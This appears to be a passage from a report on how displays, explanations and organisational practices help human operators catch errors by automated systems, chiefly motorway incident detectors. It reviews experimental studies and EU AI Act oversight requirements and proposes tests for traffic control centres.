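A deeper problem is that the theory concerns noisy perception. Bahrami and colleagues' participants could look as carefully as possible and still be unsure, so a partner's confidence gave them new information. Morar's participants could get every answer right by reading the screen and following the rule. The computer gave no confidence rating, and one would have helped them little. The computer's share of right answers also doesn't measure its sensitivity, so we can't tell whether the 25% computer fell below the 41% limit.

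The theory might work better when an operator sees a dark shape on a foggy camera image and the radar picks up a weak reflection. Both pieces of evidence are inconclusive, and each contains information that the other lacks. Knowing how strong the reflection was could then help the operator, provided that the radar is not much worse than the operator at detecting cars in fog.

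## Do displays and explanations help operators catch errors?

Designers call a display transparent when it shows what the system is doing, what data it is using, its confidence level and its predictions. For example, an operator who knows how strong a radar reflection is can weigh it against a foggy camera picture. An explanation gives the reason the system produced a particular output, such as "alert raised because an object in lane two has not moved for 15 seconds".

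Displays and explanations have both helped people in experiments, but few of those experiments tested whether people caught a machine's mistakes. The best evidence is for displays that give people more information about the road or the airspace. There is much less evidence that explaining a machine's reasoning helps its supervisors notice when it is wrong.

### What transparency and explanation are for

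In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley argues that transparency about the present and near future supports situation awareness, while explainable AI mainly builds people's mental models because it mostly explains outputs the system has already produced.

For example, a status display can warn the operator immediately that a radar unit is off. If the unit was working yesterday but raised a false alert, an engineer might later explain that it mistook a reflection from a road sign for a car. The explanation comes too late for yesterday's alert, but the operator will know what to suspect next time.

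Some evidence fits this division. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, describe a 2018 study in which drivers took over from an automated car at its request and learned the reason only afterwards. The explanations improved their understanding of the system but came too late to help with the takeover. The National Academies (2022) report that real-time transparency significantly compensates for the poorer performance of people who are out of the loop.

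The division is less sharp in practice, because an explanation that arrives while an alert is still open can affect the decision about that alert. Explanations also go out of date if the system keeps learning. After engineers retrain the software, an operator may have an inaccurate model of it even though the screen looks the same.

### Two frameworks applied to one alert

Two frameworks divide this information into levels modelled on Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published one in 2014 for people who work with robots and other automated agents. At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing and what it is trying to achieve. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, and level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

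Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply the three levels of situation awareness to explanations. Level 1 covers what the system did, level 2 why it did it, and level 3 what it will do next or would do in other circumstances.

Suppose a system reports a stopped vehicle in lane two and recommends closing the lane. The messages in the table are invented.

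| Level | Chen's transparency levels | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Stopped vehicle in lane two. Aim: keep traffic away from it. | Recommended closing lane two. |
| **2** | Vehicle stationary for 15 seconds. Traffic on both sides still moving. | Recommended closure because the vehicle is in a traffic lane and not in a queue. |
| **3** | 80% confident that a vehicle has stopped. Expects a 400-metre queue within ten minutes. | Will withdraw the recommendation if the vehicle moves off. Would not have recommended closure for a vehicle in an emergency area. |

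The frameworks differ most at level 3. In this example, Chen's level 3 contains a prediction about the road, which the operator can test by watching for the queue. SAFE-AI's level 3 contains predictions about the system, which help the operator learn how it behaves but provide little evidence about whether a car is there.

Suppose the vehicle is in a lay-by but the software has assigned it to the wrong lane. Every message in the table could still appear. The operator would find the mistake by looking at the camera, or by noticing after a few minutes that no queue was forming. The frameworks can help a designer decide what to display, but they don't ensure that the information is correct.

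Sanneman and Shah also discuss two issues that matter in a busy control room: how to set the content and frequency of explanations so that they don't overload people, and how to check whether people's trust in a system matches its ability.

### Do explanations make people trust wrong outputs?

Avetisyan and colleagues tested explanations based on the three levels of situation awareness. They showed 340 people videos of an automated car in six unexpected situations. One group received no explanation. The others received explanations, either as text or as text and speech, that covered perception alone, perception and comprehension, or all three levels.

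Participants reported the most trust, but also a higher workload, when the explanations covered perception and comprehension. Adding projection didn't raise their trust any further. The researchers paused the videos to ask participants about the situation and concluded that the explanations improved awareness, but they didn't measure whether anyone noticed a mistake by the car. Greater trust is useful only if the car is right, and it could make the car's mistakes harder to catch.

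An earlier driving study that they describe has a similar limitation, because the automated action it tested was correct. A car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, and the researchers varied the message it gave the driver beforehand. Drivers who learned only that the car was braking drove worse, because they tried to take back control without knowing why it had acted. Those who also learned the reason drove most safely but had the highest workload. The study therefore shows that an explanation can help people go along with a correct action, but not that it helps them reject a wrong one.

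An explanation can also mislead people when every word of it is true. As with slow traffic upstream, its value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears with true alerts than with false ones. Suppose 60% of alerts are true, and the message "object stationary for 15 seconds" appears with 95% of true alerts and 90% of false ones, since road signs and reflections stay still too. The probability that an alert with this message is true is:

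**(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 61%**

The message has raised the probability by about one percentage point. An operator who finds it convincing and skips the camera check is relying on almost no evidence. If the operator checks the camera and sees what looks like a stopped car, which happens with 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, the probability rises to 96%.

Some explanations may not describe the machine reliably. Srivastava and colleagues discuss LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to an AI system's output. Small changes in the inputs can change these explanations dramatically. SHAP's computing time can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs because it considers combinations of them, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues consider both methods useful for improving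 an algorithm but unsuitable for urgent, high-stakes decisions.

Morar's ramp-metering participants also became slower but no more accurate when the task included reasons. These results mean that a designer can't assume an explanation helps just because people like it or trust the system more, but they don't prove that explanations generally make operators worse at catching errors.

### Showing what is possible

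If a display shows whether a machine's advice could work, the operator may not need to know how the machine reached it. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992, aims to provide such a display. The designer works out the constraints of the job, such as physical laws and the limits of the equipment, and shows them on the screen.

To find these constraints, the designer describes the work at five levels, from its purpose down to the location and condition of each physical part. Each level shows how the one above it is achieved and why the one below it is needed. On a motorway, the purpose is to keep people moving safely. That depends on the balance between arriving and departing traffic, which depends on which lanes are open.

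Suppose 5,000 vehicles an hour are approaching a three-lane stretch of road, and any two lanes together can carry only 3,600 an hour. An ecological display could show both figures as bars. If the system recommends closing a lane and predicts no queue, the operator can see that the prediction must be wrong, because about 23 more vehicles will arrive each minute than can leave. The operator might still close the lane to protect someone in a stopped car, but would also warn drivers about the queue.

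The bars would mislead the operator if the sensor supplying the 5,000 were broken, which has been a common worry about ecological displays. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, cite several studies suggesting that such displays can help people find sensor faults if the displays contain enough information. In one study, people noticed faults fastest on the display that integrated the data least, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the one that integrated the data most.

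### Faulty advice in air traffic control

Borst and colleagues tested whether an ecological display helps people judge a machine's advice. In their simulation, participants had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. When a participant selected an aircraft, a diagram showed all the headings and speeds it could fly, with an arrow for its current course. Each nearby aircraft blocked a triangular area, and if the arrow's tip lay inside it, the selected aircraft would eventually pass too close to that neighbour. Participants could therefore check a recommended course by seeing whether it would move the tip into a clear area.

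The screen showed the aircraft at their radar positions but drew the triangles from positions that the aircraft broadcast. In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, so its triangle pointed to the wrong place. An area of the diagram could then look clear when it wasn't.

How visible this was depended on distance. For an aircraft crossing at right angles to the line of sight, the triangle would be off by roughly:

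**angle = arctan(position error ÷ distance)**

The angle is about 21 degrees at 20 nautical miles, and a careful observer might notice it. It falls to about 9 degrees at 50 nautical miles, and the researchers considered the error undetectable by eye beyond that distance.

The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology. All of them knew the diagram, but none had worked as a controller. Everyone used the diagram, and half also had a feature that linked the two kinds of data. Clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Each person worked through simple and complex traffic, with and without the fault. The system gave four pieces of advice in each scenario, and three of them were wrong when there was a fault. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one before the system carried it out.

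In complex traffic, significantly more people identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with its data when they had the links. The difference wasn't significant in simple traffic, where the mismatch was easier to see without help. The links didn't significantly change participants' workload ratings.

But people with the links didn't reject significantly more wrong recommendations than people without them. Both groups often accepted bad advice. Only three of the 16 participants rejected all or nearly all of it. Two of those three had the links, which they used mainly by clicking on triangles to find the matching aircraft.

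One reason for the gap between diagnosis and rejection is that many participants wanted manual control. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had given advice about it, whether they accepted the advice or not. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the links, used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control and then worked around the advice by steering manually. The design may have encouraged them to accept, because the "accept" button was above "reject" and fixing a conflict took at least one manual command after accepting but at least two after rejecting.

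Participants gave 349 manual commands, when 256 would have been enough. Those with the links gave more commands that changed only speed, 39 compared with 24. Borst and colleagues suggest that the links showed people other solutions, which gave them more reason to disagree with the recommendation. They see a dilemma, because a display that helps people judge advice may also make them less willing to follow good advice.

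The experiment provides modest support for using links to diagnose mismatched data in complex traffic. The diagnosis result had a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and was one of many comparisons in a study of 16 people. The acceptance figures are also hard to interpret, since a person who accepts bad advice in order to correct it has caught the error. A motorway operator might not be able to do this, because accepting a recommendation could change the signs before the operator could correct it.

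### Telling people about the conditions

Srivastava and colleagues tried giving people information about the situation instead of an explanation of the machine. In two online experiments with 90 people each, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Two-thirds of the participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. All participants saw six charts of the planned descent. Everyone then made an initial decision, saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision.

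In the first experiment, the computer was always right. Before people saw its recommendation, their choices tended to match it 60% to 85% of the time if they lacked the background information and 80% to 95% if they had it. After they saw the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the advice had made up for the missing information. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had already published these results in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence for them.

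The second experiment is the more useful test of error detection. The computer was right only 60% of the time and failed in certain weather, which the researchers didn't disclose. Background information significantly reduced people's final agreement with wrong recommendations, but even the best-informed participants agreed with around 40% of them. People with the information also reported more effort and mental demand. Their trust in the computer didn't change significantly, so a researcher measuring only trust would have missed the benefit.

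Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a way of ordering information, with the conditions shown before the recommendation. But no group saw the conditions after the recommendation, so the benefit may come from having the information rather than from its order. Only the participants who saw the conditions also learned whether the computer judged them risky or safe, and that judgement was always correct, even when the computer's later recommendation was wrong.

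Some participants also had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or "maybe". Marking the charts had no significant effect on their agreement with the computer, even when the computer was wrong. So making people examine a machine's proposal more actively seems to have helped less than telling them about the situation.

The method may work less well on a real road. The researchers designed the errors so that beginners could detect them, and they set no time limit. A motorway operator can check the weather and traffic before reading a recommendation, but may not have time to do so if a car has just stopped in fast traffic.

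### Highlighting road users in fog

Remote operators of automated vehicles face a related problem, because they see the road only through cameras. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (2026), Schrank, Kaas and colleagues had 37 people help a simulated vehicle turn left at a busy junction. Participants watched for a safe gap in the oncoming traffic and pressed a button to start the turn. They used a driver's view, a bird's-eye view and a third-person view from above and behind the vehicle, in clear weather and in fog. In half the trials, boxes highlighted the road users who mattered for the turn.

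The boxes helped most in fog, where they reduced the average collision score from 0.41 to 0.11 per trial, about the same score as in clear weather. (The researchers define the score as a share of trials, but some values are above 1, so it is probably the average number of collisions.) Participants also reported less mental demand in fog with the boxes. Averaged over all conditions, they took about five seconds longer to decide when they had the boxes. They may have been more careful, or the boxes may have taken time to interpret.

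On average, the camera view significantly affected only how quickly people decided. The view mattered more in fog without boxes, where the score was 0.65 for the third-person view, 0.36 for the driver's view and 0.23 for the bird's-eye view. The labels of the two raised views may be swapped, though. The paper lists the "third-person" camera as 30 metres up with a 90-degree tilt, which fits a bird's-eye view. The fog limited visibility to 25 metres, so a camera that high would probably show very little. Until the researchers clarify the labels, these results aren't a sound basis for designers to choose between the two raised views.

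The boxes came from a simulation and the researchers tested only correct ones, so the experiment shows that correct highlighting helps people see, but not whether they can catch incorrect highlighting. A real detector might miss a cyclist and draw no box. In fog, the box may be the only sign that a cyclist is there, and an operator who has come to rely on the boxes could take its absence to mean that the way is clear.

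### When an expected alert does not appear

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested what happens when a display leaves something out. At Coventry University, 24 people each monitored groups of three to nine automated vehicles on video and decided when one needed help. A timer showed how long a vehicle had been standing still, and a text message gave the reason. After ten seconds, the border of the video normally turned amber, meaning that the stop was probably temporary.

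The researchers sometimes removed the amber alert. When they did, participants intervened significantly more often, both when a vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected participants to miss more vehicles that needed help.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates tension and that people prefer acting to waiting. The alert may have reassured participants that the vehicle had detected the stop. A simpler explanation is that participants thought the system had failed. They had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so they could reasonably suspect a fault when it didn't appear.

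More interventions don't necessarily mean better error detection. Suppose a system gives 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. With one display, operators override 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. With another, they override 80% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Display A** | 60 | 45 |
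| **Display B** | 80 | 270 |

With Display B, operators catch 20 more errors but also intervene unnecessarily 225 more times. Removing the amber alert also made people readier to intervene, whether or not there was an error.

The experiment has other limits. Each participant saw only four events without the alert, two that needed help and two that didn't, and each was the last event for its vehicle. Participants also tended to intervene more the longer a vehicle stood still. The researchers compared unnecessary interventions only across stops of similar length, but they compared the events that needed help with all the earlier events that had needed it.

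Participants mostly followed the vehicle's text messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which the cameras didn't show. Participants suggested adding a camera view of the interior or more messages. The camera view would probably be better for catching errors, because a message could repeat the vehicle's mistake.

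Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is working as expected and no message when it is uncertain. This would help only if the vehicle could distinguish these two cases. A vehicle that failed to detect its own error would still send the message, making the operator less likely to step in.

### Matching the display to the error

The most useful display for a motorway operator depends on what has gone wrong. If the software gives the wrong location for a real car, links between the alert, the map and the camera should help the operator notice. The air traffic experiment supports this for complex traffic, where a mismatch is hard to see. A combined map like Morar's is faster to use but could hide the mismatch.

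A status display should help when a sensor has failed, because the operator needs to know the sensor's current state. But the display can show only the faults that the system detects, so a radar blocked by vegetation might still appear to be working.

If the software has drawn the wrong conclusion from good data, the operator needs to know the traffic conditions or the limits of the road to check its advice. The Mars experiment supports giving people such information when they have time to use it and the error leaves visible signs. In fog or darkness, highlighting can help an operator see vehicles that the detector has found, but the operator needs another source of information about those it has missed.

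Explanations of individual outputs may be most useful after an incident, when the operator is less busy and an engineer can check whether the output was right. Trainers should include false alerts that came with convincing explanations in training, so that operators learn when an explanation alone doesn't justify skipping the camera check.

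## What does effective human oversight require?

A good display can help an operator notice that a machine is wrong, but the operator must also be able to do something about it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

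### Four conditions

To oversee a system effectively, a person needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to choose the right action. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk and giving proper weight to everyone's interests.

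Situation awareness and the internal task model are both part of epistemic access. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers need to know what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are, how they could intervene and what each intervention would do. An operator needs situation awareness to know the system's current state, and a task model to know how closing a lane would affect traffic. To know the risks, the operator also needs a model of the automation.

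An operator can know all this and still be unable to prevent harm. Suppose a car stops in lane two of an unlit motorway at night. The operator sees it on camera, knows that the detector has missed it and expects another driver to hit it within minutes. This operator would get a perfect score on a freeze probe. But a cable fault has cut off the overhead signals, and the nearest traffic officer is 15 minutes away, so the operator can only phone for help and watch. Sterz and colleagues also warn about pseudo-options, which only seem to give a person influence. If the "close lane" button still lit up when pressed, the operator might rely on it and not phone.

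The other two conditions, self-control and intentions, can fail in the same control room. Sterz and colleagues describe overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person lacks what they call self-control, and soon lacks epistemic access too. Intentions can suffer if managers tell an operator to protect stranded drivers but judge the operator by how few lanes close.

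The four conditions come from a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and whether an operator meets them depends largely on how much knowledge or power counts as "sufficient". If investigators decide this only after an accident, they can always conclude that the operator's knowledge was insufficient, which is as circular as blaming "lost awareness". A road authority can avoid this by deciding beforehand what operators need to know and be able to do, and testing whether they meet those requirements.

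### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
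- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Sterz and colleagues match (a) and (c) to epistemic access, (b) to both epistemic access and self-control, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Little in the article corresponds directly to fitting intentions, since the law deals with what people do. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This omission is serious on a motorway, because an operator who doesn't know that someone has turned a detector's camera may misjudge every alert the detector sends.

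Misses are also harder to fit into the list than false alarms. An operator can override a false alert under (d), but when the detector misses a vehicle, there is no output to override. Only the duty in (a) to monitor for malfunctions clearly covers misses. Stopping the detector under (e) doesn't make the road safe, because someone then has to find stopped cars without it.

The organisation that uses the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. But most of the responsibility lies with the provider, who has to work out suitable oversight measures. The Act gives few details about the technical design of these measures.

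### Is an incident detector high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic among the high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be one that a national government has identified as a critical entity under a separate directive. Systems that only inform people or improve efficiency don't count.

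The guidelines include systems that monitor for situations that may directly lead to physical harm, as long as the systems directly protect the infrastructure. A stopped car in a live lane is such a situation, but it is less clear that alerting an operator counts as direct protection.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes. The page doesn't mention a detector of stopped vehicles. Its closest example is a system that warns an electricity grid's control centre of possible outages. The Commission considers this system not high-risk because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. But the page classes another grid system as high-risk, although it also detects anomalies and supports decisions,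 in this case about critical functions such as shutdowns.

The Commission reasons that a wrong warning from the outage detector doesn't cause an outage, but it doesn't consider outages the detector misses. A false alert about a stopped car may also do little harm if an operator checks it, but a missed car can lead to a death. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system can also be a safety component because its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose. An incident detector could qualify on that basis. However, the guidelines also consider whether there is a backup, and a control room has cameras and phone calls, which could count against that classification.

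Under the draft, a detector that only alerts an operator would therefore probably not be high-risk, while one that changes signs or speed limits by itself might well be. The English system, which automatically put a warning on the signs, would be closer to the second kind, though the Act doesn't apply to England's control rooms. A detector may also be exempt from the rules if it only performs a "preparatory task". The Dagstuhl participants listed the meaning of this exception as an open question.

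If this reading is right, the law has a gap. A detector can fall outside Article 14 because an operator makes the decision, and then Article 14 doesn't require anyone to ensure that the operator can decide effectively. The Commission may still change its position. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, says that the examples aren't exhaustive and may be updated.

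The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III don't apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It moved the rules' start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes 12 assumptions that make organisations expect too much of oversight, and illustrates each one:

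| Mistaken assumption | Main example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | **Experiment:** 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions |
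| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's risk scores |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group couldn't change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
| Operators have the means to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres had too much work and too little guidance |
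| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | **Experiment:** 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with AI advice |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Doctors often lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a tool that predicts violence |
| Operators are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television before a fatal crash |
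| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for issuing debt notices |

Only two of the 12 main examples are experiments. In one, radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the other, clinicians chose worse treatments when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

The other ten are real cases, which show that an assumption can fail but not how often. Some also have several possible causes. For example, the EDPS attributes the two 737 MAX crashes partly to over-reliance on automation, but also says the pilots distrusted it.

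EDPS reports a larger experiment, in which the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. This is better evidence than Robodebt that intentions matter, though it doesn't show how traffic operators would behave when a stranger's life is at risk.

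### Two frameworks from one seminar

The Dagstuhl seminar brought together specialists in AI, psychology, law and philosophy. They adopted Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. They described oversight as the last layer of protection against risk and said it depends heavily on the other layers. They counted situation awareness among the human factors that affect oversight, along with workload, motivation and training.

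One group considered remote operators who oversee a fleet of automated vehicles and step in when one requests help. It recommended giving these operators the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible actions before they take over. The group also asked whether a safe state always exists, since a car that stops when it cannot handle a situation may be safe in a car park but not in a fast lane.

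*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) developed the seminar's ideas into a fuller framework with three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

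In a traffic centre, an operator rejects a false alert, an engineer finds out why it keeps happening, and the regulator checks that the detector meets its targets. If the engineer never reads the operator's log, the operator may have to reject the same alert every evening for years.

Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Noticing and interpreting correspond roughly to Endsley's perception and comprehension, while availability depends on things like a working camera. To intervene, the overseer also needs the ability and authority to act, and some action must be feasible at the time.

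Neither framework comes from an experiment. The seminar report records what experts discussed. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore help people spot gaps in a plan, but Gaube and colleagues didn't test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

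### Tests for a traffic centre

A traffic centre can turn these requirements into testable practices. The tests below apply the requirements to motorway alerts, and their numbers are invented except those from the English tests.

Operators need enough time for each alert. At the average rate in the 2023 English tests, a control room with four schemes would receive about 30 alerts an hour. Suppose one operator checks them all. If alerts arrive at random and checks vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time an alert waits before the operator looks at it:

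**average wait = share of time busy × average check time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)**

| Average check | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 seconds | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 108 seconds | 90% | 16.2 minutes |

Even when the operator is free for a quarter of the hour, alerts wait four and a half minutes on average. By then many of the cars will have left. The centre should set a maximum wait in advance and record how long each alert waits, especially in the busiest hour. If waits exceed the maximum, the centre needs more staff, quicker checks or fewer false alerts.

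Operators also need independent evidence. For each alert, the log should record whether the operator had a working camera or another source that the detector didn't use. The centre can then calculate the share of alerts that nobody could properly check. The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews a decision. This review is more independent if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. Motorway operators rarely have time for this while an alert is open, but a colleague could later review recordings of a sample of rejected alerts.

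Operators should have the authority to reject an alert in practice as well as in their job description. In the Polish job centres, advisers could formally override the algorithm, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report. A traffic centre should therefore require as much paperwork for accepting an alert as for rejecting one. It should also test regularly that rejecting an alert stops the signs from changing.

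EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases, and says this raises questions about the officers' independence. But agreement alone can't show over-reliance, as with Morar's participants. The centre needs to know how often operators reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

Planted faults can show this. In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. A traffic centre could similarly insert a recorded alert with the wrong location. It should do this only when the road is quiet, and keep the alert from changing the road signs, so that the exercise doesn't endanger drivers. Faults meant for busy periods should be tested in a simulator.

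The centre should also plant correct alerts that look doubtful, or operators could pass by rejecting everything suspicious. Individual scores should be interpreted cautiously, because an operator who catches 18 of 20 faults scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Operators also need regular practice without the aid, as Bainbridge recommended. For an hour each month, an operator could look for incidents using only cameras and calls while a colleague receives the detector's alerts and steps in if necessary. The centre would record how many stopped vehicles the operator finds and how quickly, and compare the results over a year. Training should also expose operators to the detector's failures. EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures directly became less likely to follow automation uncritically, though Sterz and colleagues note that the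 benefits of training seem inconsistent across studies.

Finally, the centre needs records of misses, which never appear in the alert log. It can estimate the number of misses by comparing the detector's alerts with independent reports. Suppose that in one month the detector found 80 stopped vehicles, and police patrols and callers reported 50, including 40 that the detector also found. The detector found 80% of the independently reported vehicles. If it also found 80% of all stopped vehicles, there were 100, and it missed 20, including 10 that nobody reported.

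This estimate is probably too low. Callers and the detector both find a car that stands for half an hour more easily than one that stops for a minute, so the independent reports contain too few of the hard cases. The centre should check the estimate against a random sample of camera footage.

### Can a human check make things worse?

Sterz and colleagues describe critics of human oversight who argue that adding a person can make decisions less accurate. Like Bainbridge, these critics find it ironic that organisations ask people to correct a machine meant to outperform them. People may accept the machine's errors and override it when it is right. The critics add that there is little evidence that people and machines together reliably do better than either would alone.

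The critics are right that this can happen. A human check raises accuracy only if the operator corrects more outputs than they spoil:

**share of errors caught × machine's error rate > share of correct outputs overridden × machine's accuracy**

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and the operator catches 60% of its errors, the operator improves accuracy only if they override less than about 3.2% of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6%. So the more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for an equally skilled operator to improve its accuracy.

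But accuracy weights all errors equally, while the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and wrongly advises leaving a lane open in 50 cases where a car has stopped in it. The operator corrects 30 of these but also closes 57 lanes unnecessarily. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.3%, even though the operator has protected 30 stopped cars and caused only delays in the other 57 cases. Most road authorities would probably accept that. If the operator's mistakes instead left lanes open around stopped cars, the operator's review would do harm, and the authority should change or remove it.

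Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that in some studies people caught a machine's errors. They also describe a way to divide the work, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has produced more accurate decisions on certain tasks. It wouldn't help with a car that the detector missed, because no alert would appear.

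The second objection is that oversight mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to overseers, who become scapegoats. In the Uber case, the driver was too distracted to act in time, but American investigators also found that the company's system did too little to make sure she was watching.

Sterz and colleagues' account answers this objection well. They argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An operator with a dead "close lane" button, or with 16 minutes of alerts waiting, lacks at least one of these and so doesn't deserve the blame for the result. This is a moral argument, and a court may use a different test. A centre's records of waiting times, broken cameras and rejected alerts could still help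 an investigator determine whether the operator had a real chance to prevent the accident.
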